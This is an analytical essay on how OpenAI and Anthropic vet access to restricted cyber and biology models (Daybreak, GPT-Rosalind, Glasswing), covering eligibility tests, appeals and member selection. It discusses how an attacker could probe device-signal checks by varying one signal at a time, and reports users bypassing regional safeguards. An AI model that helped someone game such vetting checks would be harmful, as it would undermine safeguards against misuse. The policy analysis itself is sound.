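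The checks can also exclude people because of where they are or who manages their account. Daybreak isn't available in every region. FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* reports that OpenAI was tightening restrictions on "high-risk entities and jurisdictions" when it introduced the key requirement. Some employees can't turn on Advanced Account Security because their employer manages the account. In the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a member since April describes having this problem with a work address. OpenAI's support staff suggested a personal account, so the member opened one, passed Persona's check and was then told the account might be ineligible.

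### Ranking people by what they contribute

Passing every check doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI lists four factors in its decisions: identity and trust verification, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". It doesn't say how much each factor counts, and it introduces the list with "such as", so it may consider others.

The fourth factor concerns how much good the applicant would do with access, which is *B* in the threshold formula. The identity and risk checks mostly concern *p*, the chance of misuse. This difference can decide a case. Suppose one applicant is a student who wants to secure her family's online shop, another is a consultant who protects dozens of hospitals, and the harm from misuse is 999. The figures in this example are invented.

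| | Chance of misuse | Benefit | Highest acceptable chance of misuse | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.05% | 0.2 | 0.02% | Refuse |
| Consultant | 0.25% | 5 | 0.5% | Admit |

The consultant is admitted although he is five times as likely to misuse the model. The student might reasonably object that she is the safer applicant, and that her refusal was based on how important her work is, not on suspicion of her.

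OpenAI's April statements seem to support the student. She wants to defend herself, but the company ranks her below the consultant and has centrally decided that she may not, at least with this tool. OpenAI could reply that it needs to rank applicants only where access is scarce or especially dangerous, as with Red. That rule would be defensible, but the company applies the factor to all of Daybreak.

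It's also unclear how OpenAI would measure an individual's contribution. The setup steps for Blue collect a payment plan, a security key and an identity document, none of which shows what the applicant does for anyone else's security. OpenAI may ask about an applicant's cybersecurity capabilities and planned work during the review. If it doesn't ask, it either ignores contribution in that application or infers it from information the applicant never knowingly supplied.

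For companies, the factor favours those with many customers. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names Accenture, IBM, KPMG, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare among the partners that may use Daybreak models in services they sell. Ordinary members may use the models only for internal work. This makes sense if the aim is to protect as many systems as possible, since one security vendor can reach clients who would never apply on their own. It also gives already large firms a commercial advantage, which is hard to reconcile with Matin's remark about winners and losers.

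"Strengthen" is also both a description and a value judgement, so two reviewers could disagree about whether an applicant's work counts. OpenAI used a standard that is easier to check in February, when it offered $10 million in credits for security work and looked for teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. But newcomers have no such record, so this standard would reward past contribution even where the purpose is to predict future contribution.

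### The August removals

On 19 August 2026, members of Daybreak Blue began to report on OpenAI's forum that their access had disappeared. *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) describes a member who had used the programme for more than a month and lost access without an email or warning. Support staff attributed the loss to a technical issue affecting a limited number of users and told him to reapply. He did, and was told, "Your identity couldn't be verified or your account is ineligible at this time." Support then said it could not restore the earlier approval or change the new result. Another member in the thread exchanged more than 20 messages with AI support without learning her status or why it had changed. *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* describes a third member losing access one day after the welcome email.

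OpenAI replied on its help site that it had "corrected a technical issue in our verification process and removed access" from the affected accounts. It called this its own error and apologised. Members could reapply if they had received an email telling them to, but OpenAI would judge them under its current requirements and did not promise to restore anyone's access.

That explanation has two possible readings. A fault may have wiped out valid approvals, which is how the members understood it. Or an earlier fault may have approved people who didn't qualify, and OpenAI removed them when it found the mistake. The second reading fits the wording somewhat better, since OpenAI says it made the removals after correcting the issue. It would also explain why some people failed when they reapplied. But OpenAI didn't identify the fault or publish the number of accounts affected, so members who lost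 access couldn't tell whether the mistake was their approval in July or their removal in August.

OpenAI should have restored the approval of anyone who had lost a valid one. Someone it had approved by mistake had a weaker claim to stay, though she may have relied on the approval when she bought a plan and a security key and began work for a client. Advance notice would have helped her even if the removal was correct.

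### Notice, reasons and appeal

Different procedural protections correct different mistakes. A member who receives notice learns that her access has changed and from what date. She can then finish urgent work, move to another tool, or realise that somebody else has altered her account, but notice alone won't reverse a bad decision.

People who are told why they were refused or removed can correct faults on their own side, and OpenAI gives reasons in some cases. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a member reports a July email stating that he had lost access only because he no longer had an eligible paid plan. He bought a plan, but the verification page then kept asking him to retry without approving or clearly refusing him. OpenAI now also tells members which requirement they fail when their security settings no longer qualify.

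An appeal corrects a mistake made by the AI company. If a scanner misreads a valid passport, the applicant has nothing to fix and needs someone with the authority to check the passport and overturn the result. A second attempt is a weaker remedy because the scanner may misread the passport again. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a software developer going through a related OpenAI identity check says that his Taiwanese ID, written in Chinese, failed to match his account, which was in English. He knew the reason and had a passport with his name in English, but the system wouldn't let him submit it. Even a second attempt would probably have helped him.

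In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher says that he passed Persona's ID check but was still told he was unverified or ineligible. He was already a member of Anthropic's programme, and a teammate had got into OpenAI's after several tries on different devices. OpenAI's staff replied that they could not override or explain the result and that the programme did not support retries or appeals, although the page kept displaying a prompt to retry. He suspected a bug caused by an earlier application he had mistakenly made as an organisation, but OpenAI's message was equally consistent with a mismatched document, a suspicious device or a judgment about his expected contribution. His account is one side of a dispute, and threads like this can't be used to estimate how often such refusals happen, because people who pass without trouble have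 little reason to post.

OpenAI has since relaxed the rule slightly. An applicant may try again if the verification page offers another attempt, but support staff still can't override a refusal or describe the checks behind it. OpenAI does have people who hear other kinds of appeal. Users who believe it deactivated their account by mistake can submit a form, and approved Daybreak members can ask support to look at a clearly defensive request that the safeguards blocked. A refused applicant has no equivalent, though a refusal affects all her later requests.

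### Which reasons would help an attacker

A developer can reply that giving detailed reasons for a refusal teaches bad actors how to pass. An attacker who learns that he was refused because of his device will buy another one. This objection applies strongly to some reasons and very little to others.

| Reason for refusal | What an honest applicant could do | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
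| No eligible plan or security key | Get one | Get one, as the rule intends |
| Expired, blurred or mismatched document | Send a better one | Improve a forgery |
| Unsupported region | Stop trying | Claim to live elsewhere, at the risk of failing the ID check |
| Too little evidence of security work | Send a CVE credit or a client's reference | Invent evidence, which a reviewer can check |
| Link to an account banned for abuse | Explain a shared computer | Hide the link next time |
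| Suspicious combination of device signals | Very little | Change one signal at a time until he passes |

A developer could usually disclose the reasons in the first four rows safely. OpenAI already publishes its requirements for plans and keys, and its *API Organization Verification* lists expired, blurry and mismatched documents among common causes of failure in the related check. The same is true of low expected contribution. Telling the student that her project ranked too low would reveal nothing about how OpenAI detects criminals, though the company would have to admit that it ranks people.

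The last two rows are harder. A developer could give only a broad category, such as "security risk", but an attacker would still learn that they had been flagged. Identity checks reduce this danger somewhat. Someone testing a spam filter can send a thousand messages for almost nothing, whereas each new attempt to get into Daybreak should require another real or stolen identity, if OpenAI limits attempts per person.

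Secrecy is also a poor reason to refuse appeals, because a reviewer can examine the whole file, including the device signals, and tell the applicant only whether the decision stands. Not knowing the evidence against her would seriously handicap the applicant, but the reviewer could still catch a misread document or a wrongly linked account.

A persuasive liar may win an appeal. If a misuser does 99 times as much harm as a legitimate user does good, an appeals process must restore more than 99 legitimate users for each misuser it admits to do more good than harm. The ratio should be lower for Blue, because it added little on OpenAI's test of advanced requests. That test doesn't measure help with simpler tasks, such as finding flaws, so it can't show that a mistaken approval for Blue is harmless.

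### What banks' experience suggests

Banks have faced a similar problem for much longer. The law requires them to identify their customers and watch for money laundering, and regulators can fine them heavily if they fail. Some banks have responded by dropping whole categories of customer, a practice called de-risking. Charities that send money to war zones are among those affected, even when nobody has accused them of wrongdoing.

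The threshold formula helps explain why. Suppose a bank earns £1,000 from a charity's account and would lose £5 million in fines and legal costs if the charity turned out to be financing terrorism. If the bank counts only its own gains and losses, and ignores the food and medicine the charity delivers, it should close the account once the chance of terrorist financing exceeds about 0.02%. A developer might refuse too many people for the same reason, since it collects a subscription fee from a legitimate researcher but would take much of the blame for a widely reported attack.

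The comparison is weaker in other respects. OpenAI has commercial reasons to recruit defenders, and its contribution factor lets it count benefits to others, which the bank in the example ignores. A refused researcher also keeps ordinary ChatGPT and may get access from another developer, as the applicant with Anthropic's approval had done, whereas a charity that no bank will serve may be unable to pay its staff.

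Banks also have a better excuse for not explaining a refusal, because in many countries it is a crime for a bank to tell customers that it has reported them to the authorities as suspicious. OpenAI cites no such duty when it declines to explain a refusal. Even where the ban applies, a bank can still tell a customer about an ordinary problem, such as an expired passport.

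## GPT-Rosalind and biology access: which purposes count as beneficial

OpenAI relies on vetting even more in biology than in cybersecurity. Only approved organisations can use GPT-Rosalind, its family of models for the life sciences. GPT-Rosalind-5.5, released in June 2026, is the company's flagship GPT-5.5 with further training on biology. According to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained this version not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and uses control over access as the "primary safeguard". Applicants must persuade OpenAI that their research is good for the public, as well as that their staff are trustworthy.

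### What remains when the model stops refusing

OpenAI uses automated monitors that can block an unsafe answer from its general models in real time, but it doesn't use them for GPT-Rosalind-5.5. It trained the model to refuse malicious requests that would "meaningfully enable biological weaponization", and the model keeps GPT-5.5's refusals of harmful cyber requests. Only approved customers can question the model, so outsiders can't test where those refusals begin. After admitting a customer, OpenAI looks for misuse with automated classifiers, account signals and, where available, specialist review. If it finds a problem, it can ask the customer for information, narrow their access or revoke it.

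A real-time filter can block a dangerous answer before it reaches the user, though it also stops some honest work. If a reviewer flags the answer later, the user already has it, and revoking the account won't take back a laboratory protocol. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a legitimate customer produces a benefit of 1 without the filter and 0.7 with it, while a misuser does harm of 999 without it and 100 with it. Removing the filter adds 0.3 of benefit for each legitimate customer and 899 of harm for each misuser, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that a customer is a misuser is below about 0.03%. Admitting a customer with the filter on is worthwhile up to about 0.7%. Customers whose risk falls between those two figures should get access with the filter.

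By November OpenAI had introduced tiers that work somewhat like this. Its help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a Discovery tier for everyday work such as analysing data and planning experiments. This tier runs the 5.5 model with its own safeguards and stricter monitoring. The Research tier, for frontier biology, also includes the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which only a limited set of organisations can use. Discovery customers need a further review to move to the Research tier.

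Approval to use GPT-Rosalind-5.5 adds little capability for some customers, such as virologists, who mostly get fewer refusals. OpenAI rates both GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and GPT-5.5 "High" for biological and chemical risk, which is below "Critical". GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 53.3% on questions about errors in unpublished laboratory protocols, compared with 44.1% for GPT-5.5. On a virology test, it scored 51.2%, compared with 53.7% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had not trained it specifically on virology or on creating biological threats.

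### Three tests and a list of uses

The application form, OpenAI's *Request access*, sets out tests of governance, security and beneficial use. For governance, an organisation needs a process for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person accountable for safety. For security, it must give access only to individuals with an approved need, withdraw it promptly, and protect accounts from theft. The person who submits the form also goes through a government ID check. These requirements mostly concern keeping the model from people who might misuse it, and a reviewer can check many of them against documents.

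To pass the beneficial-use test, an organisation must be doing "legitimate scientific research with clear public benefit". OpenAI gives biomedical science, public health and biodefence as examples. The word "clear" probably favours work that is close to a product. In 1987 Japanese researchers reported strange repeated sequences in the DNA of a gut bacterium and could not say what they were for. Those repeats, now known as CRISPR, later led to a method of gene editing. Researchers applying to study them in 1987 could not have described a clear benefit, although a generous reviewer might have counted the work as "advancing biomedical science".

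The word "public" leaves unclear whether a treatment counts if few patients can afford it. The wording also covers benefit but not risk. OpenAI considers an activity's risk when it later reviews flagged use, but a reviewer who applied the admission test literally could approve a project whose danger outweighs its clear benefit.

OpenAI has a separate programme for organisations that want to use its mainline models for biology. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the research purpose must be "consistent with the applicant's institutional mission", and the customer may use the models only for "legitimate, beneficial, and institutionally authorized" activities that it described in its application. OpenAI lists what these may include:

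- biomedical research
- clinical and public-health work
- development of therapies, vaccines, diagnostics and medical countermeasures
- genomics, bioinformatics, computational biology and analysis of biological data
- support for laboratory research
- biosafety, biosecurity and responsible-research activities
- regulatory, quality-assurance and compliance work
- scientific education under an institution's supervision
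- life-sciences diligence, which presumably means the checks investors make before putting money into a company

Most items on the list are activities that people can do for very different purposes. One genomics team might look for the cause of a childhood disease while another looks for mutations that let a virus evade vaccines. The reviewer can't distinguish the two using the list alone, so they still have to decide what "beneficial" means.

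Checking whether a request fits the applicant's mission is more useful for detecting pretence. If a freight company applies for help with growing viruses, the mismatch suggests that someone has stolen its identity or is using it as a front. That is evidence about *p*, the chance of misuse in the threshold formula. The check doesn't assess whether the mission itself is good, so a military laboratory that studies toxins would pass easily. "Clear public benefit" concerns *B*, the value of the work, on which honest experts may disagree.

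### Who has been eligible since April

Only Enterprise customers in the US could qualify for GPT-Rosalind when it launched on 16 April, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) names the drug makers Amgen and Moderna, the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific and the non-profit Allen Institute among the first customers.

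OpenAI next opened access to government bodies and builders of defensive tools. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, it offered to pay for access for developers working on areas such as outbreak modelling and early detection, and developers anywhere could apply. One of the first developers, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, screens orders for synthetic DNA. OpenAI also gave access to selected US government and allied partners with approved public-health or biodefence missions.

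In *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind*, OpenAI announced that other organisations outside the US could apply, and offered an OpenAI-managed workspace to those without an Enterprise account. The preview stage ended on 11 September. Heads of academic laboratories at US universities can now apply through a separate Rosalind Academic Plan. Foreign academics have no equivalent plan and need an agreement through their institution. A small laboratory cannot get the model through a supplier either, because OpenAI forbids approved customers to offer it to outsiders in a product or service.

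### Testing the wording on disputed cases

OpenAI's choice of customers settles some disputed cases. For the others, its wording supports only an inference.

| Applicant | Outcome | Known or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Large drug company | Admitted | Known: Amgen, Moderna and Novo Nordisk are customers |
| US laboratory working on state biodefence | Admitted | Known: OpenAI presents Lawrence Livermore as a government partner |
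| Biodefence agency of a state that is not a US ally | Probably refused | Inferred from the limit to US and allied government partners |
| Established institute that makes a virus more transmissible in order to study it | Uncertain | Inferred: the terms neither name nor exclude such work |
| Community laboratory | Probably refused GPT-Rosalind, with a better chance in the mainline programme | Inferred from the governance and security tests |

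A commercial motive clearly doesn't disqualify an applicant. OpenAI presents its work with Novo Nordisk as a way to bring treatments to patients faster, which is reasonable, since patients benefit from a drug whether or not its maker wanted a profit. It is less clear whether OpenAI would accept work that benefits hardly anyone but the company doing it, such as altering an old drug slightly to win a new patent. The mainline programme accepts due diligence by investors, so OpenAI evidently doesn't always require a direct benefit to patients. OpenAI also charges for GPT-Rosalind, so it gains financially from interpreting "public benefit" broadly.

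Biodefence is one of OpenAI's examples of beneficial use. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which also designs US nuclear weapons, works on countermeasures to emerging biological threats. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use GPT-Rosalind to screen mutant enzymes for therapies, countermeasures and "emerging biothreat characterization". To characterise a threat, scientists may need to learn what would make it more dangerous, and a rival state could reasonably ask how that research differs from preparing a weapon.

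The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also distinguishes by purpose, allowing work with dangerous agents for protective and other peaceful ends. The Soviet Union signed it and then hid a large weapons programme inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug organisation. A government's stated purpose is weak evidence when that government can build a whole institution to hide the real one. OpenAI limits its government route to US and allied bodies, so it largely judges the government instead of the work.

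Developers can have financial ties to the public bodies they assess. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the lab's scientists apply to either company for access, that company will be judging an institution it helps to fund.

Gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, is harder to classify when the organism is a dangerous virus. Anthropic's enforcement decisions give some indication of how a developer might react. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* describes a May 2026 request for help with a grant application that proposed making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's filter blocked the request. The company accepted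 that such research can contribute to vaccines and treatments, but was particularly concerned about the project's link to a military research institute because the application described the researchers as civilians.

In another case, a researcher outside the US exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals and spreads through the air. Anthropic called the work dual-use and acknowledged that the researcher had "a credible institutional context". It banned the accounts in both cases, but the users had also bypassed its regional restrictions, so the bans don't show that Anthropic would reject the same research from an approved laboratory.

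Scientists disagree about the value of such work. The virologist Wain-Hobson, in *Anthropic Park*, argues that experiments like the chikungunya project can't produce anything useful, and that the only reason to do them today is to threaten or do harm. Norman and Bailey, in a *Nature* article excerpted by Homeland Security Newswire, want dual-use policies to reflect new risks from AI, but also stress that genetically modifying viruses has wider benefits to society. They are discussing a much broader field than Wain-Hobson is, and might well agree with him about the chikungunya project.

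The threshold formula needs another term for these projects, because honest researchers can cause harm too, through an accident or by publishing a dangerous method. Let *A* be the expected harm from a legitimate project. Admission is then worthwhile only if

(1 − *p*)(*B* − *A*) > *pH*.

If the benefit is 1 and the project has a 0.1% chance of an escape with a harm of 2,000, *A* is 2. The left side is then negative, so OpenAI should refuse even a laboratory it trusts completely. Wain-Hobson in effect sets *B* at zero, so any danger is too much for him. OpenAI's governance and security tests mostly address *p*, and it trained the model to refuse only malicious requests. A reviewer would therefore have to consider *A* in the beneficial-use test.

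US funding policy addresses that danger more directly. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* describes a July 2026 ban on federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The government defines this as research with outcomes that could have significant negative consequences for society, such as making an agent more transmissible or immunisation less effective. Projects that might meet the definition can still get funding, but only after institutional and federal review that includes an independent body. OpenAI could give its reviewers this definition, which is more precise than "beneficial", but it would have to decide for itself how to treat lawful, privately funded projects.

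Community laboratories are shared workshops where members of the public can do biology. Both OpenAI programmes are for organisations, so the laboratory would have to apply on its members' behalf. If its mission is to let people experiment, almost any project would fit it. Governance is probably the greater obstacle. For the mainline programme, OpenAI asks customers to attest to controls such as periodic access reviews and a named lead who monitors insider threats, and to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. Customers must also cover certain third-party claims against OpenAI if someone uses the access in breach of the terms. Few volunteer groups could safely promise all this for a changing membership. A supervised course might have the best chance, since education is an approved use.

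### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic has a stricter default. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks, Help Net Security reports, and a weaker model answers them instead. When Anthropic offered free and discounted subscriptions to 10,000 scientists, it kept those in biology and chemistry on its Opus models. It explained that Fable would continue to block professional biology and drug-development questions because of their dual-use risks.

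Researchers who need more can seek access to Mythos through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government for professionals doing research and development. In September the programme was still an invitation-only beta, and IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), an analysis by an AI consultancy, noted that Anthropic had described its vetting only in general terms. By November, Anthropic was inviting life sciences researchers to apply.

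OpenAI admits selected US government agencies as users, while Anthropic worked with the government to establish its programme. Officials may know more about biological threats than a company does, but they may also prefer research that serves national priorities. An applicant whose work doesn't serve those priorities might reasonably want to know how much influence officials have.

Anthropic also takes a different technical approach, relaxing the filters around a general model instead of training a specialist model to answer. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, reports that Anthropic's developer guide lists the same classifier categories for Mythos 5.1 as for Fable, and infers that approved users still face checks, but with a different threshold. If so, Anthropic can still stop a misuser whom its vetting missed, but the checks will also interrupt some approved research.

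Anthropic also has its own interests in biology. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that the company runs a laboratory for physical experiments, intends to start drug programmes, and bought the startup Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock. A spokesperson said the laboratory isn't specifically for drug discovery, but a small drug company that applies for access to Mythos might still have to describe its plans to a future competitor. Anthropic could reduce that conflict of interest by keeping its reviewers separate from its drug researchers and letting an outsider hear complaints.

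### The case for judging by purpose

A filter that checks only the text of a request has to treat everyone who sends that request the same way. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an improvement to such a filter that cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. The company expected the change to affect mainly everyday questions, such as those about symptoms, laboratory results and coursework. These are fairly easy to tell apart from dangerous requests. For dual-use work such as designing viral shells, reliable information about the sender's purpose would help more than a better reading of the text.

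Blanket refusal therefore stops useful work along with harmful work. OpenAI acknowledges on the page for its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, an institutional scheme, that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims. In June, Cremieux warned in *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone* that Anthropic's claims about biological risk could bring heavy regulation and slow the discovery of new treatments. Neither source measures how much useful work is lost, but if a general model refuses most professional biology, as Fable does, some of the refused work is almost certainly valuable.

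A recorded purpose also lets the developer check whether later use matches it. Suppose a company gains access to develop a diagnostic test for influenza, and one of its accounts starts asking how long the virus survives in fine droplets. A public-health team might ask the same question to improve ventilation, but it is unexpected from a diagnostics company, so OpenAI could ask for an explanation. OpenAI already monitors GPT-Rosalind-5.5 for use that is "materially inconsistent" with the approved purpose. An applicant can lie on the form but then has to keep every request consistent with the lie or risk drawing attention.

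### Whose purposes an institution will endorse

The main objection is that these tests favour work that an institution already supports. A toxicologist who suspects that her employer's pesticide is harming farm workers would need her employer's authorisation under the mainline programme's terms. She is unlikely to get it, even though her research would have an obvious public benefit. Parents who want to investigate a rare disease that no company or university is studying have an equally good purpose but no institution to support their work. A drug company with a less urgent project can easily meet the same requirements.

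OpenAI has sensible reasons to want an institution's approval. The approval process can involve biosafety and ethics committees, which know more about the project than a distant reviewer does, and it gives OpenAI someone to hold responsible. But an employer may also refuse for a reason unrelated to safety, such as that the findings would cost it money. A developer could instead accept approval from an independent biosafety committee. The toxicologist would then have a route to access if she could find a committee willing to supervise someone its institution doesn't employ.

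## Project Glasswing: whose systems and countries are protected first

Biologists and penetration testers can apply to the programmes described so far, but Anthropic mostly chose the users itself when it introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave it to organisations that would repair their own code, and code that others depend on, before attackers had a similar tool. Many more organisations wanted the model than received it, so Anthropic had to decide whose software to secure first.

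### How Anthropic chose the members

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven partners on 7 April: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access to the model, but Anthropic didn't name them. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits to pay for members' use. Volunteers who maintain open-source software could apply through a separate scheme.

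On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, bringing the total to about 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the new organisations come from more than 15 countries and from industries with little presence in the first group, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Many are companies or non-profits whose code runs inside a large number of other organisations. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model.

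Anthropic also explained what the members have in common: a successful attack on their code "could be catastrophic". For most members, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Since the estimate covers only "most" members, 100 million isn't a minimum for entry. Anthropic didn't define "affect" or publish how it counted, so someone who can't log in to an online shop for an afternoon might count the same as someone whose hospital cancels an operation.

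### What counting people favours

There is a good argument for starting with widely used software. A flaw in Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, is present in every copy of the affected version. If one member finds the flaw and the maintainers fix it, a hospital in Lima outside Glasswing can install the fix. Giving fifty places to organizations that work on shared code can therefore protect far more people than giving them to individual hospitals, many of them in countries with no member.

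That benefit reaches only people whose systems run the shared code and whose technicians install updates. Nobody at Microsoft will find the flaws specific to a land registry or tax system written for one country. Attackers can also learn from a published repair where the flaw was. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in one test the model took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. Once attackers have a comparable model, an organisation that takes months to install updates could be in more danger after a repair comes out than before.

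An absolute count also works against small countries. Only about 16 countries have more than 100 million inhabitants. Software that served every person in Sweden would reach roughly 11 million, so a Swedish company could approach Anthropic's figure only with customers abroad. A Swedish system built only for national use could never come close, however badly the country would suffer without it.

The count leaves out how much access would help, too. Let *N* be the number of people a major attack would affect, *q*₀ the yearly chance of such an attack if the organisation doesn't get the model, and *q*₁ the chance if it does. The expected number of people spared is

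*N* × (*q*₀ − *q*₁).

Anthropic's stated principle covers *N* and, through the word "catastrophic", how badly each person would suffer, but not the difference in brackets. A company with thousands of security engineers might have found most of its flaws without Mythos Preview. But the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for exceptional security, so strong defenders may also gain a good deal.

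### Four applicants for two places

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Country A is large and rich, and its two applicants have customers worldwide. Country B is small and poor, and its two applicants mainly serve customers there and in neighbouring countries.

| Applicant | People affected (*N*) | Chance without access (*q*₀) | Chance with access (*q*₁) | Expected people spared |
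|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company, country A | 500 million | 1% | 0.8% | 1.0 million |
| Phone company, country A | 200 million | 2% | 1% | 2.0 million |
| Payments company, country B | 40 million | 10% | 4% | 2.4 million |
| Water company, country B | 5 million | 30% | 20% | 0.5 million |

Under one of the rules below, each government picks a company. Country A's government picks the phone company because its ministers and soldiers carry the company's phones. Country B's government picks the water company because a failure there would leave the capital without water.

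| Rule | Who gets the two places | Expected people spared |
|---|---|---|
| Most people affected | Cloud and phone companies | 3.0 million |
| Least defended first | Water and payments companies | 2.9 million |
| One place per country, given to the applicant with the most people affected | Cloud and payments companies | 3.4 million |
| One place per country, given to the government's choice | Phone and water companies | 2.5 million |
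| Largest expected reduction | Payments and phone companies | 4.4 million |

Each rule leads to a different pair of applicants. Choosing by the number of people affected, the rule closest to Anthropic's principle, spares only slightly more people here than putting the least defended first. It spares more than letting each government choose, but fewer than admitting the most widely used applicant in each country. These results depend on how much access reduces the cloud company's risk. If access cut that risk to 0.5% instead of 0.8%, admitting the company would spare 2.5 million people, and the two companies with the most people affected would together spare 4.5 million, close to the best possible 4.9 million. So Anthropic's principle works well if the model helps strong defenders a lot. The first members found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within weeks, which is some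 evidence that it does.

Someone who accepts all these numbers but believes that the worst-off have the strongest claim would start with the water company, even though that would spare fewer people. The IMF's *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (2026) warns that emerging and developing economies may be disproportionately exposed, because they have fewer resources and attackers may look for regions with weak defences. But an organisation that can't protect its own systems will probably struggle to protect its access to Mythos, so Anthropic's security requirements would tend to exclude it. It may also have nobody to repair the flaws it finds. A developer that wanted to put the weakest first would do better to send them engineers or finished repairs than the model.

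Equal shares by country would be feasible in one respect, since 200 places are enough to give one to each of the 193 members of the United Nations. Every state would then have somebody who could examine the systems that only it uses. But Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would get the same share as India, with 1.4 billion. Russia, Iran and North Korea, which Anthropic lists among the sources of state-sponsored attacks, would each get a place too. Few supporters of equal shares would want that, so they'd need an exception and someone to decide which states it covers.

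One reason to let each state judge its own needs is that officials usually know which national systems have no backup. In a democracy, voters can also punish them for choosing badly. But a government might nominate a company owned by a relative of the president, or an intelligence service that would rather secretly exploit a flaw than have it repaired.

### The countries Anthropic would not name

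Most of what the public knows about the June group comes from the press. The Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* cited a person familiar with the matter and listed 14 countries: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. It also named the South Korean companies Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom, the financial networks Swift and Euroclear, the military alliance Nato, and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Some of the newcomers were American, which brings the total to 15 countries. Anthropic wrote "more than 15", so at least one is missing, which could be the UK.

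Anthropic refused to confirm any of this. "We're not disclosing the specific organizations or the list of countries publicly," it said in a statement quoted by the information-management magazine IDM. Rubrik, a US data-management company, has since announced its own membership, and the European Commission confirmed in September that ENISA had the model. Anthropic updated its Glasswing page in October, but in mid-November the page still listed only the eleven original partners.

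If the Financial Times' list is nearly complete, Anthropic can't have chosen members only by the number of people affected. Of the world's ten most populous countries, only the US and India had members. Brazil isn't on the list, although its central bank runs Pix, a payment system that more than 150 million people use. Neither is China, where the messaging and payment app WeChat has over a billion users. Every country on the list is either a US ally or on fairly good terms with the US. That fits the launch announcement, in which Anthropic called the defence of critical infrastructure a priority for "democratic countries" and wrote that the US and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. Anthropic seems to have decided which countries it was willing to help before it considered how many people would be affected.

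ENISA and Nato don't fit the stated principle very well either. ENISA advises governments and companies on security and doesn't maintain software for 100 million people. It can warn member states about what such models can do, which is a sensible reason to admit it but not the one Anthropic gave.

Keeping the member list secret has some justification, because thieves could use it to work out whose accounts are worth stealing. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that Justin Beals, who runs the security company Strike Graph, acknowledged that members become high-value targets but still objected that "opacity is not a security strategy". Country names would help thieves very little, so Anthropic could have published the number of members in each country and industry. A Brazilian official could then at least have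 learned whether Brazil had any members.

### Who asked and had to wait

By late April, Britain was the only country outside the US with access. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model and confirmed that it could carry out complex attacks that no earlier AI could. The European Commission had met Anthropic at least three times, but they hadn't agreed on how to share the model, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic's New AI Model Sets Off Global Alarms*, a reprint of a New York Times article. Of the eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe that Politico asked about the model, only Germany's BSI confirmed that it had opened talks with Anthropic, and it hadn't been able to test anything, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

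Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American banks and power plants, also did not have access yet. The National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications and secures American ones, had access.

European banking officials objected on grounds of competition as well as safety. JPMorganChase could search its systems with Mythos while its European rivals couldn't. Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, called for all relevant institutions to have access "to avoid competitive distortions", according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). His argument suggests another rule, under which a developer would admit all the main competitors in an industry or none. Becker reported for Reuters that Michael Theurer, the chief banking supervisor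 at the same central bank, urged the EU to ask either Anthropic or the Trump administration for the model, so he evidently thought Washington might have a say in who got it.

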